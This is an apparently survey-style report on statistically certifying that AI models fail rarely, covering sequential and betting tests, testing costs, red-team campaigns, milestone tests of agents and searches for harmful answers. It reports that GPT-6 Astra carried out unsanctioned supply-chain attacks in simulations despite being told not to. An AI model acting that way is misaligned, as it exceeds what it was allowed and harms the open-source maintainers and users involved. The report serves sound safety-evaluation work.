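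Khosravi and Huo apply betting to their hospital chatbot, where at most 5% of released answers may fail the automatic check. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, selects which answers the hospital may release. The hospital keeps fine-tuning the model on its own data during use, so the failure rate may change over time. The method has to work on this one stream of answers, without data from other hospitals.

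The chatbot answers each question five times and takes the majority answer. The share of the five that match it gives a confidence score, which the method recalibrates on separate data. Each of 15 possible cut-offs for the score has its own bettor, who bets that answers passing the cut-off fail less than 5% of the time. The hospital uses the most permissive certified cut-off and releases nothing until one is certified. The automatic check runs on every answer, including those the hospital withholds, because checking only released answers would provide no data on those that pass only a more permissive cut-off than the one in use.

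Testing 15 cut-offs gives 15 chances of a false certificate. The simplest version of the method divides half the error budget equally among them. With a total budget of 5%, each bettor must then reach 600 units instead of 20, which raises the evidence required from 3.0 to 6.4 nats. The other half covers the chance that released answers fail more often than their true rate. Even so, the method guarantees only that the observed share of failures stays below the limit plus an allowance, which shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. In the experiments the allowance was between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points, which is large next to a limit of 5%.

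The experiments measure whether the share of failures among released answers ever goes over the limit itself, without the allowance, and how many answers the method releases. Khosravi and Huo ran three sets:

- On eight question sets from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, the method never broke the limit in 480 replayed streams. At the main settings, which had limits between 5% and 25%, it released 53% of answers on average. A rival method called NEX-Conf broke the limit in 142 of the 480 streams. Another, CRC, never did, but released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit.
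- In five tests with models that were learning as they answered, the method broke the limit in none of 100 replications and always released at least half of the answers.
- In 16 tests with answers arranged in deliberately difficult orders, the method again never broke the limit, but in nine of them it released nothing at all.

The third result contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that the method satisfied the limit "on every cell" without refusing to release answers. In the nine tests, the method stayed within the limit by releasing no answers, and CRC also did this in nine tests. The replications reuse the same answers in different orders, so 480 clean streams are weaker evidence than 480 independent deployments would be.

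### How much "rate-optimal" promises

Khosravi and Huo call their certification time "rate-optimal". Let Δ be the distance between the limit p_u and the actual failure rate, and consider a single cut-off that lets every answer through. Their upper bound on the average number of answers before a certificate is

$$E[N] \ \le\ \frac{4\,(\ln(1/\alpha) + 1)}{\Delta^2}$$

The paper's lower bound is the two-rate floor, which for small margins and errors is about 2p_u(1 − p_u) × ln(1/α)/Δ². Both bounds grow as ln(1/α)/Δ², which is all that "rate-optimal" means. At a limit of 5%, the constant is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 in the lower bound and 4 in the upper bound, about 42 times as large. The ratio depends on the limit because only the lower bound includes the variance. It is about 12 at 20%, where the paper ran most of its main comparisons, and about 200 at 1%.

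Part of the gap comes from slack in the proof, and part comes from the small stake the proof uses. Suppose the failure rate is 3% and α is 5%. A bettor with the best stake needs about 610 answers, while the upper bound is 40,000. The proof uses a fixed stake of Δ/2, or 0.01, which is 42 times smaller than the best stake. A bettor with that stake would need about 15,000 answers on average, so the bound is almost three times too high even for the smaller stake.

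The stake in the proof also depends on the margin, which the hospital doesn't know, so the method that Khosravi and Huo run estimates the margin from earlier answers and divides the estimate by (1 − p_u)². The best stake uses p_u(1 − p_u) instead, a divisor 19 times smaller when the limit is 5%. Even with a perfect estimate, their method would need about 6,900 answers, 11 times as many as with the best stake. Changing the divisor would keep the error guarantee, because Ville's inequality holds for any permitted stake. At low limits, a larger stake would therefore speed up certification, although Khosravi and Huo say that only a wider margin can.

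They state that the estimated stake attains the same rate as the fixed one, but their proof covers only the fixed stake. The statement can hold for a given margin as α shrinks, but not for all margins at a fixed α, because the bound Agrawal and colleagues proved adds the double logarithm for any test that doesn't know the margin.

The upper bound becomes even looser when a cut-off withholds some answers. The paper defines the margin per answer generated, so a cut-off that releases half the answers halves the margin and raises the bound fourfold, to about 160,000 answers in the example. But twice as many answers would be enough, because the evidence arrives half as fast.

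The experiments can't show how long certification takes when it starts with no data, because the method places bets on a separate calibration set before each stream begins and may already hold certificates when the first question arrives. Khosravi and Huo report that certifying again after a restart takes roughly 100 to 400 answers. That is plausible when the limit is 20% or more and the model's failure rate is well below it. For a model with a 3% failure rate under the hospital's 5% limit, certification would take longer even with the best possible stake.

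## What certification costs

A developer who runs a safety test pays for tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and for people's time judging the answers. For short chat answers, the judging costs far more than the tokens. For AI agents that work on a task for hours, the runs alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per certificate.

### From trials to tokens

Wang turns the minimum number of trials into a minimum token cost. In his model, a program sends questions to a "stochastic oracle" (any AI system whose answers are partly random) and scores each answer as right or wrong. Question and answer tokens have separate prices, and answer tokens usually cost more. He defines "certification token complexity" as the lowest expected cost of any test that keeps both error probabilities at or below ε.

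The expected bill follows from Wald's identity, with the cost of a trial in place of its evidence:

$$E[\text{total cost}] = E[N] \times E[\text{cost of one trial}]$$

This holds even if failures use more tokens than clean trials. Suppose a refusal takes 200 tokens and a harmful answer takes 2,000. A model that fails 1% of the time then averages 218 tokens per trial. The expected total is 218 tokens times the expected number of trials, even though every rejection ends on a long answer. Wang assumes a finite set of questions and a limit on answer length, which bounds the tokens used in any one trial.

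In the running example, with errors of 5%, the floor for a safe model is 850 trials, and Wang's upper bound for his version of the SPRT is about 1,400. If a trial takes 2,000 tokens, the cheapest possible test therefore uses between 1.7 and 2.8 million tokens on average. The ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as ε shrinks. With c as the average cost of a trial, both then behave like

$$c \times \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_s, p_u)}$$

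Wang's conclusion that the required number of trials grows logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks and quadratically as the margin narrows therefore applies to tokens as well. Cutting α from 5% to 0.5% in the running example, with β still at 5%, multiplies the floor by 1.8, to 1,550 trials or 3.1 million tokens. Keeping α at 5% and halving the margin by raising p_s to 1.5% multiplies the original floor by about 4.5, to 7.6 million tokens.

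Wang also gives a shorter formula for small margins, ln(1/ε)/Δ², which he describes as correct up to a constant factor. It leaves out the variance, so it is no use for planning how many trials to run. In the running example, it gives about 30,000 trials, while the full formula gives 960.

Wang's claim that the lower bound holds "even with adaptive queries", where the tester picks each question based on earlier answers, also needs care. The general proof divides the evidence required by the most evidence any single question can provide. To make the result match the SPRT, Wang then assumes that every question has the same chance of a wrong answer, so it makes no difference which question the tester picks. If questions differ, some may give more evidence than the average one, or the same evidence for fewer tokens, and the proof no longer shows that the bound matches the SPRT. Wang lists the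 case where questions take different numbers of tokens among the open problems.

He also warns that the formula gives only the average number of trials. In the running example, the SPRT takes an average of 870 trials on a safe model, with a standard deviation of roughly 550, so a tester who plans for exactly 870 will often run out before reaching a verdict.

### The price of one certificate

A recent test of AI agents can be used to estimate costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens.

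The table applies this rate to certificates at three unsafe rates, with p_s always half of p_u and both error probabilities at 5%. A short trial is a question and answer totalling 2,000 tokens, which costs about half a cent. Human grading costs $2 a trial, assuming two minutes per answer at $60 an hour. The last column prices each trial as a long agentic run at $168, excluding grading.

| Unsafe rate p_u | Minimum trials on a safe model | Tokens, short trials | Human grading, short trials | Long agentic runs |
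|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,710 | $8 | $3,400 | $288,000 |
| 0.1% | 17,300 | $79 | $35,000 | $2.9 million |
| 0.001% | 1.73 million | $7,900 | $3.5 million | $290 million |

The token prices for short trials are probably too low. Answer tokens usually cost more than question tokens, and they are likely to make up a larger share of a short exchange than of an agentic run, where the model's earlier output is repeatedly processed as input. But even at ten times the price, tokens would cost a small fraction of what human graders cost. At p_u = 0.001%, grading takes about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person. The tester also needs 1.73 million independent draws from the test distribution, which someone has to collect or write.

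The $168 for an agentic run is also a rough guide, because it is a median and Wang's formula uses the mean, which is higher if a few runs last much longer than the rest.

Long runs also take time. At 15.4 hours each, 1,710 runs would take three years if done one after another. A tester who does 100 at once and checks the score after each batch can finish in about 12 days, or somewhat more because each batch lasts as long as its slowest run. If the score crosses its limit early in a batch, the remaining runs in that batch are wasted. That is at most 99 runs, so working in batches is well worth it when the test needs 1,710 or more.

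Grading an agentic run can be trivial or very expensive. In the network test, a program could check whether the agent had recovered the administrator's password hash, but a person may have to read what the agent did to decide whether it did anything harmful along the way. Much of the 73.1 million tokens is presumably the same text read again at every step. Even if only 1% were new, reading it at 250 words a minute would take a person about 37 hours per run. At $60 an hour, that costs 13 times as much as the run itself.

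The cost per run has fallen. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the same network, so 1,710 of its runs would have cost $735,000. But a certificate covers only the model tested. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose aviation-style certification for AI systems, with a new certificate required after each material update. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluations as getting longer and more expensive while quick release cycles leave less time to run them.

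*Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that stops repeating a test question once the estimate for that question is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. Those savings are relative to a plan that repeated every question ten times whether or not the repeats were useful, and the method aims at a precise estimate rather than a verdict with a fixed α. A tester therefore cannot apply them to the minimum number of trials needed for certification. A plan of 2,000 trials can be more than is needed to estimate an average score and still too short to certify a failure rate below 0.1%.

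### Testing for twenty hazards at once

Regulators usually worry about several kinds of failure. Suppose a test covers 20 hazard categories, such as help with weapons, fraud or self-harm, and each category has its own trials with p_s = 1% and p_u = 2%. Whether the tester must tighten the error limits depends on what the certificate claims.

If a single certificate requires a model to pass the tests in all 20 categories, α can stay at 5% for each test. A model that is unsafe in even one category passes that category's test at most 5% of the time, and the other 19 tests can only lower its chance of being certified.

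If β is 5% in each of the 20 categories and the results are independent, a model that is safe in every category passes all the tests only 36% of the time and is falsely rejected the other 64%. Dividing β by 20, to 0.25%, brings the overall chance of a false rejection back to 5% or less. This raises the floor for a safe model from 850 to about 950 trials per category. It more than doubles the floor for detecting a model that is unsafe in a given category, from 677 to about 1,400.

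Suppose that each category gets its own certificate, and a model can earn some without the others. With α at 5%, a model that is unsafe in all 20 categories has a 64% chance of earning at least one false certificate. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester divides α by 20. This raises the lower bound for a safe model to about 1,760 trials per category.

| Claim across 20 categories | α per category | β per category | Minimum trials per category | Minimum trials in total |
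|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: each category judged alone | 5% | 5% | 850 | 17,000 |
| One certificate, for passing all 20 | 5% | 0.25% | 950 | 19,000 |
| Separate certificates, all true together | 0.25% | 5% | 1,760 | 35,200 |
| The same, and a safe model earns all 20 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1,910 | 38,200 |

Dividing an error limit among the categories is called the Bonferroni correction, and it works even when the results are correlated. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) derives this correction and another based on R. J. Simes's test. Simes's test sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/20, the next with 2α/20 and so on, which makes it easier to pass than Bonferroni. But a pass shows only that at least one of the 20 capabilities is below its limit, so certifying each capability separately requires a further step.

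These corrections add few trials because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the error limit. Dividing up the failure rate adds many more. Levy and Perl propose a "risk budget", in which the regulator sets one overall limit and gives each type of failure a share of it. If the overall limit is 1% and 20 types of failure each get a twentieth, the rate for each type has to stay below 0.05%. Certifying that takes at least 34,500 trials, even if graders check each answer for all 20 types at once, compared with 1,710 for certifying only the overall rate. The extra trials protect against a model that does well on average but badly on one hazard, and for the most serious hazards that protection is probably the main reason for testing.

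### What published evaluations can support

Kaur checked whether eight public evaluation suites have enough prompts to support the conclusions their users want to draw. For each suite, she simulated 8,000 comparisons at its number of prompts between a model assumed to cause harm 1% of the time and another assumed to cause harm 0.5% of the time. The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), one of the two most widely cited suites. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model.

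Her harm rates are assumptions, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The results therefore show what a test of a given size can detect, but little about the quality of the prompts.

Comparing two models takes more trials than checking one model against a fixed limit, because both models' failure rates are uncertain. The comparison takes 7,358 prompts in total. With the same error rates, a fixed-length test of one model against a 1% limit takes about 1,990 trials, and the lower bound for a sequential test is about 1,230.

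Kaur is more positive about certification. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts that the rule of three requires at an unsafe rate of 1%. But the rule allows no failures, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time passes all 520 AdvBench prompts only 7% of the time. Allowing one failure keeps false certification under 5%, but the model still passes only 27% of the time. With 2,100 prompts and up to 13 failures allowed, it passes about 83% of the time. At a limit of 1%, only the largest suite gives a model this good a fair chance of passing.

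At a limit of 0.1%, even that suite is too small. A model that fails at exactly this rate would get through 2,100 prompts without a failure 12.2% of the time, and through AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Kaur advises reporting the upper limit that the data support, which for 520 prompts without a failure is 0.57% at 95% confidence. Developers seldom publish enough data for others to calculate this limit. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, she found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

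Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reach a similar conclusion about dangerous capabilities, such as skills that would help in an attack. They applied exact tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims. By the rule of three, even 100 attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of almost 3%. The two also find that an SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, close to the 44% saving on a safe model in the running example. That reduction would not make up for a tenfold shortage of trials.

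A company can run enough trials to test for a limit of 0.1% when it has a large stock of real tasks and grades them automatically. OpenAI reran internal coding tasks in simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in 54,218 tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. If each flag is one failed task, Astra's failure rate is 0.063%. In a test of 0.05% against 0.1%, these results would give 3.5 nats of evidence for the lower rate, more than the 2.94 that Wald's limit requires. They would not be a valid certificate, because nobody fixed those rates in advance and a flag is not a confirmed failure.

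It takes very few trials to distinguish two failure rates that are far apart. In September 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

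Distinguishing an attack rate of 6.3% from one of 29.2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes an average of at least 16 runs if the model has the lower rate and 11 if it has the higher. An SPRT would accept the lower rate after 11 runs without an attack, and the higher rate after attacks in both of the first two runs or in three of the first eight. At $168 a run, 16 runs would cost about $2,700. Small agentic evaluations are therefore good for detecting large changes in behaviour between one model and the next, but they cannot certify that an attack is rare, even for GPT-5.5, which completed none.

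### Who should set the limit

Developers benefit from a high p_u because it makes the test shorter and easier to pass. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, and the range of inputs it covers, before testing starts. They argue that engineering cannot determine this probability because, like a speed limit, it reflects how much harm a society will accept. They say no major framework for regulating AI specifies such a probability, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST.

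An authority needs to set only the test distribution, the rule for what counts as a failure, and p_u and α, which protect the public. The developer can choose p_s and β, because these affect only its own testing costs and chance of passing. This gives developers a reason to build safer models. With p_u at 1%, a developer confident of a failure rate of 0.2% can plan for a floor of about 550 trials, compared with 1,710 at 0.5%.

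It matters whether the legal limit is used as p_s or p_u. Wang suggests setting the target at the required level of reliability and choosing a lower level as the one to reject, which makes the legal limit p_s. If the law allows a 1% failure rate and the tester sets p_u at 2%, the SPRT has a 79% chance of certifying a model with a 1.25% failure rate, which breaks the law. A regulator who wants to enforce the limit should set p_u at the legal limit instead.

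Kaur offers a way to decide how strong the evidence should be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. The data should then be 100 times as probable under the safe rate as under the unsafe rate. With a safe rate of 0.5% and an unsafe rate of 1%, that takes 915 clean prompts. The weak point is the starting odds, because a developer and a regulator are unlikely to agree on them. If the model were ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe, 458 clean prompts would be enough, but the test would need 1,372 if those odds were reversed.

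The best argument for a numerical limit is that others can check it. Someone who repeats the test can show that a certificate against a published number is wrong, but can't do the same for a company's statement that it followed a careful process. If the number is fixed in advance, everyone also knows how many trials to pay for, and a developer can't choose the limit after seeing the results.

One objection is that the certified limit may not measure the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that thresholds for dangerous capabilities can be quite abstract, so evaluators have to test for something simpler. They cannot find out whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Even a precise limit would then apply only to answers on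 that test. Levy and Perl similarly concede that a badly chosen range of inputs leads to a certificate against a flawed measure.

A failure limit can also be too low to test. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours, and say that developers can calculate the necessary sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. For a limit of one failure in a billion trials and 99% confidence, the inequality gives about 2.3 billion billion trials. Even the shortest possible test, in which the model never fails, takes 4.6 billion.

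They hope to avoid such numbers by fitting a bell curve to the system's confidence scores and reading the failure probability off its tail. In one check on language models, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That is good for a failure rate of a few percent, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Aviation also certifies conventional flight software without relying on failure counts. Levy and Perl explain that engineers review the source code, analyse the control flow and prove that the software works correctly, but that none of this is possible for a large neural network.

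Numerical limits make most sense for failures that are common enough to count, such as harmful advice in 0.1% or 1% of conversations. If a catastrophe must happen less than once in a billion uses, an authority can state that limit, but no practical number of trials will show that a model meets it. Kaur argues that for such failures the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

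## How to get more evidence from each trial

Once a regulator has fixed the two failure rates and the tolerated errors, the lower bound on the number of trials falls only if each trial provides more evidence on average. Testers can attack the model more cleverly, choose inputs where failures are likely, prove part of the claim, or record more than a pass or a fail. Most of these methods need an assumption that plain sampling doesn't, and a certificate can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

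### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, usually report their attack success rate. Kaur argues that this is the wrong measure. What matters is the gap between how often an attack works on an unsafe model, q_u, and how often it works on a safe one, q_s. If the attack fails, the evidence in favour of "safe" is

$$\ln \frac{1 - q_s}{1 - q_u}$$

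If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a failure is nine times as probable when the model is safe. The failure therefore provides 3.17 bits (2.20 nats) of evidence that the model is safe. A benchmark of fixed prompts needs about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

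Her figures cover only campaigns that fail. Campaigns sometimes succeed against a safe model too, so the minimum depends on the average evidence over both outcomes, kl(q_s, q_u). The table gives her figures and the minimum, which is calculated with error limits of 5%.

| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Evidence from one failed campaign (nats) | Average evidence on a safe model (nats) | Minimum campaigns on a safe model |
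|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.41 | 0.012 | 217 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | no finite number |

An attack that works on half of unsafe models can therefore be far more useful than one that works on 90% of them. The third row also shows why the average matters. Kaur counts five failed campaigns as 2.92 bits of evidence when the attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, but a safe model would resist all five only about once in 13,000 tests.

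The extra assumption is that the tester knows both success rates. Measuring q_u requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. A few runs on the control aren't enough. Nine successes in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 61%, and a failed campaign would then provide 0.83 nats of evidence instead of 2.20. The rate on safe models is even harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on this rate, which understates the evidence.

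A trial here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly overstate the evidence, and Kaur thinks this is the most likely way to misuse her method.

The certificate also becomes a claim that a skilled attacker probably can't do to this model what they can do to the control, rather than a claim about how often the model fails in ordinary use.

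### Sampling where the failures are

Suppose a medical chatbot fails only on questions about drug doses, which make up a tenth of all questions. A safe model that fails on 1% of all questions then fails on 10% of dose questions, and an unsafe model that fails on 2% of all questions fails on 20% of them. If the tester asks only about doses, the evidence per trial on a safe model rises from 0.00312 to 0.0367 nats, and the lower bound on the number of trials drops from about 850 to 72.

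Testing only the risky inputs saves more trials when those inputs make up a smaller share of the total. For example, if every failure occurs in a known 1% of inputs, the lower bound for telling a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% falls from 17,300 trials to about 160.

This works only if the remaining inputs cause no failures. A chatbot that fails on 10% of dose questions and 2% of everything else has an overall failure rate of 2.8%, well above the unsafe rate, but the concentrated test certifies it about 95% of the time because the test includes only dose questions. Kaur describes the extreme case, where the test hardly ever samples the region where harm occurs, so a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

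Importance sampling avoids this by drawing extra trials from the risky region while still testing the rest. Each failure then counts with a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the input in the stated distribution}}{\text{probability that the tester draws it}}$$

If half the trials are dose questions, a failure on one of them counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 failures, and a failure elsewhere counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In 1,000 trials, a chatbot that fails on 10% of dose questions and nothing else produces about 50 failures. Their weights add up to about 10, which gives the correct overall rate of 1%.

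A certify-only test with α at 5% needs at least 960 plain trials on such a chatbot. Asking only about doses would reduce that to 82, if the tester could assume that the rest is safe. Without that assumption, most of the reduction disappears. Splitting the trials evenly between doses and other questions takes about 570, because the tester still has to show that failures are rare among the other nine tenths of questions, and only half the trials address that.

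Very large weights cause another problem. If only one trial in 1,000 comes from outside the risky tenth, a failure there has a weight of 900, but a test of 500 trials has a 61% chance of including no trials from there. In the betting test, the stake can't exceed 1/(w − p_u), where w is the largest weight, because a failure with that weight would otherwise push wealth below zero. When w is 900, even a chatbot that never fails needs about 135,000 trials for a certificate, compared with 149 under plain sampling.

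Ray and Thakkar therefore allow importance weights only when each input in a region has at least a minimum probability of being drawn. They describe the weights but do not test them, because their example programs are small enough for exact calculation.

### Proving part of the claim

A proof can replace the assumption that the rest of the inputs are safe. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's possible inputs into regions and use a solver, which checks logical statements, to try to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout each region. They run the program only on inputs from regions where the solver can't reach an answer. The final margin of error is the sampling uncertainty plus the total probability of any regions that neither method covers.

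The saving can be enormous for rare failures. By the rule of three, sampling alone takes about 3 billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. Suppose a proof covers all inputs except a region with probability w. The failure rate inside that region may then be as high as 10⁻⁹/w, so the number of clean runs falls to

$$n \approx \frac{3w}{10^{-9}}$$

If w is one in a thousand, 3 million runs are enough, and if it is one in a million, 3,000 are enough. If w is one in a billion or less, no runs are needed.

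These figures are calculated, and the experimental results were less dramatic. On a program that classifies server loads, the combined method took about 520 runs to decide whether the failure rate was above or below a threshold, however close the rate was to it. Plain sampling was still undecided after 200,000 runs when the rate was within 0.05 percentage points of the threshold. But on 126 programs from a software verification competition, the combined method gave the narrower interval on 64 and plain sampling on 62. The combined method also gave an exact answer for 59 programs, which sampling cannot do.

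The method assumes that the solver is correct and that the tester knows the input distribution exactly. The implementation handles only deterministic programs with integer arithmetic. No one can currently produce such a proof for a large language model's answers. Ordinary programs around the model are more realistic targets. If an AI agent can move money only through a payment program that rejects transfers above a limit, a proof that the program enforces the limit rules out oversized transfers whatever the model does. The tester can then use the trials to test for harms that the payment program can't prevent.

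### Grades instead of pass or fail

Most safety tests reduce each answer to a 0 or a 1, which can throw away evidence. Suppose a judge sorts answers into clean, borderline and harmful. A safe model gives 1% harmful and 4% borderline answers, while an unsafe one gives 2% and 8%. Counting only harmful answers provides 0.00312 nats per trial, as before. Using all three grades provides

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.02} + 0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.08} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} = 0.0167 \text{ nats}$$

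Using three grades instead of two reduces the lower bound from 850 trials to about 160. By the data-processing inequality, merging grades can never add evidence, but how much evidence it loses depends on how often each model gives borderline answers. If both models gave borderline answers 4% of the time, three grades would provide almost exactly the same evidence as two.

A tester who relies on borderline answers therefore assumes that models that give more harmful answers also give more borderline ones. Suppose an unsafe model gives 2% harmful answers but only 3% borderline ones, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid borderline answers. Its harmful and borderline answers total 5%, the same as the safe model's. Both kinds move the score by ln 2, so the test can't distinguish the two models and certifies the unsafe one about 95% of the time.

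A stricter judge has a similar effect. Kaur notes that also flagging borderline answers raises the failure rate, which can make it possible to test for a rare category of harm with a benchmark of feasible size. The certificate then covers the broader category, and the rate of serious harm must still be inferred from it.

Some tests average a numerical score instead of counting failures. The betting method works for any score between 0 and 1, but an average of 0.01 could mean one disaster in 100 answers or a trace of harm in every answer. If one of these matters more, the regulator has to design the score to reflect that before the test starts.

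### Checkpoints in long tasks

A long agentic run produces much more information than its final success or failure. Suppose a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, has four milestones that the agent must pass in order. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent completes the task less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 full runs, all of which must fail. If the tester instead starts the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone, eight failed runs per milestone are enough, or 32 short runs in total.

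Testing each milestone separately saves trials because the success rates multiply. If the agent passed each of the four milestones 10% of the time, it would pass all four in a row once in 10,000 attempts, and a 10% success rate is easy to rule out. More generally, if the product of the four success rates is at least one in 10,000, the chance that the agent fails all eight attempts at every milestone is at most 3.4%.

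Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such a record says about an agent that can keep trying. They use published tests of two Gemini 1.0 models, which failed ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, the record supports, at 97.5% confidence, a claim that the agent completes the task with probability at most 1%. How many attempts the claim covers depends on what a failure costs the agent:

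- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the claim covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof.
- If the agent keeps all its progress, the claim covers only 10.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. An agent that keeps its progress needs only one success at each milestone, while an agent that starts over after a failure needs four successes in a row. An evaluation that doesn't state how much progress a failure erases omits a detail that changes the result almost twentyfold.

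The crucial assumption is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Suppose that on one attempt in ten the agent finds a trick that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise it passes none. It then passes each milestone 10% of the time, but it also completes the whole task 10% of the time, a thousand times as often as you would predict by multiplying the milestone rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check this assumption. They also cite earlier work that found milestone methods can underestimate success on complete tasks.

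The certificates also require a record with no successes. An agent that easily passes the first milestone is unlikely to produce such a record, so the tester should leave that milestone out before testing and treat it as always passed. In the example of one in 10,000, the other three milestones then need 22 failures each, or 66 in total. The tester can't drop a milestone after seeing the agent pass it, because the error guarantee covers only plans made before seeing the results.

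### Searching the possible answers

A developer can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which an outside tester usually can't. All possible answers to one prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree for harmful answers instead of sampling at random until one appears.

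The search works in four steps:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction.
2. Extend the partial answer that scores highest on a combination of its probability and its alignment with this direction.
3. When a partial answer is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
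4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm. It needs no confidence level, because the model would give each answer in the total with the probability counted for it. If the harmful direction is a poor guide, the search finds less of the probability of harm, but the bound still holds.

In their experiments on small models, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per method, the search found harmful answers in nearly every setting, while ordinary sampling never found any. The search's largest lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in a million. Sampling would need roughly 750,000 answers on average to find a harm with that probability. Many of the other bounds were far smaller, down to about 10⁻³⁴. In three of the experiments, though, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, which is a crude test of harm.

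The method can show that a model breaks a limit on a given prompt, but it can't certify that a model meets one, because the unsearched part of the tree may contain harmful answers. To prove a limit of one in a million this way, a tester would have to check branches containing all but a millionth of the total probability. The bounds also apply to one prompt at a time, so they do not yet limit p, the failure rate over the whole test distribution. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

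### Cheap predictions

Grading is often the most expensive part of a test, so another approach is to let a cheap model predict the grades and pay people to correct some of them. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a fixed pool of N test items. Before grading starts, a small language model predicts the score of every item. Each newly graded item then gives an estimate of the average score over the pool:

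$$\frac{\text{sum of earlier grades} + \text{sum of predictions for the rest}}{N} + \frac{\text{grade} - \text{prediction}}{N \times \text{chance of choosing this item}}$$

The first term is biased if the predictions are wrong. The second term corrects this bias on average, however bad the predictions are, because it gives more weight to items the method was unlikely to choose. Good predictions make the correction small, so the estimate varies less.

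When failures are rare, even a highly accurate predictor may not help. Suppose 1% of answers are failures, and the predictor catches 80% of them with no false alarms. If the tester picks items at random, using the predictor cuts the variance by about four fifths. If it also flags 1% of the clean answers, it is still right almost 99% of the time, but the false alarms alone add as much variance as the original failures, and the tester would do slightly better to ignore it.

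Targeting which items to grade helps because the flagged answers make up less than 2% of the pool and graders can check a large share of them. *CELEUS* favours items whose predictions it estimates are likely to be wrong. It also gives every remaining item at least 40% of the chance it would have under random selection, which limits how large the weights can get.

The table shows the median number of graded items needed for a 95% confidence interval five percentage points wide, on three standard language benchmarks.

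| Benchmark | Standard betting method | *CELEUS* without predictions or guided choice | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

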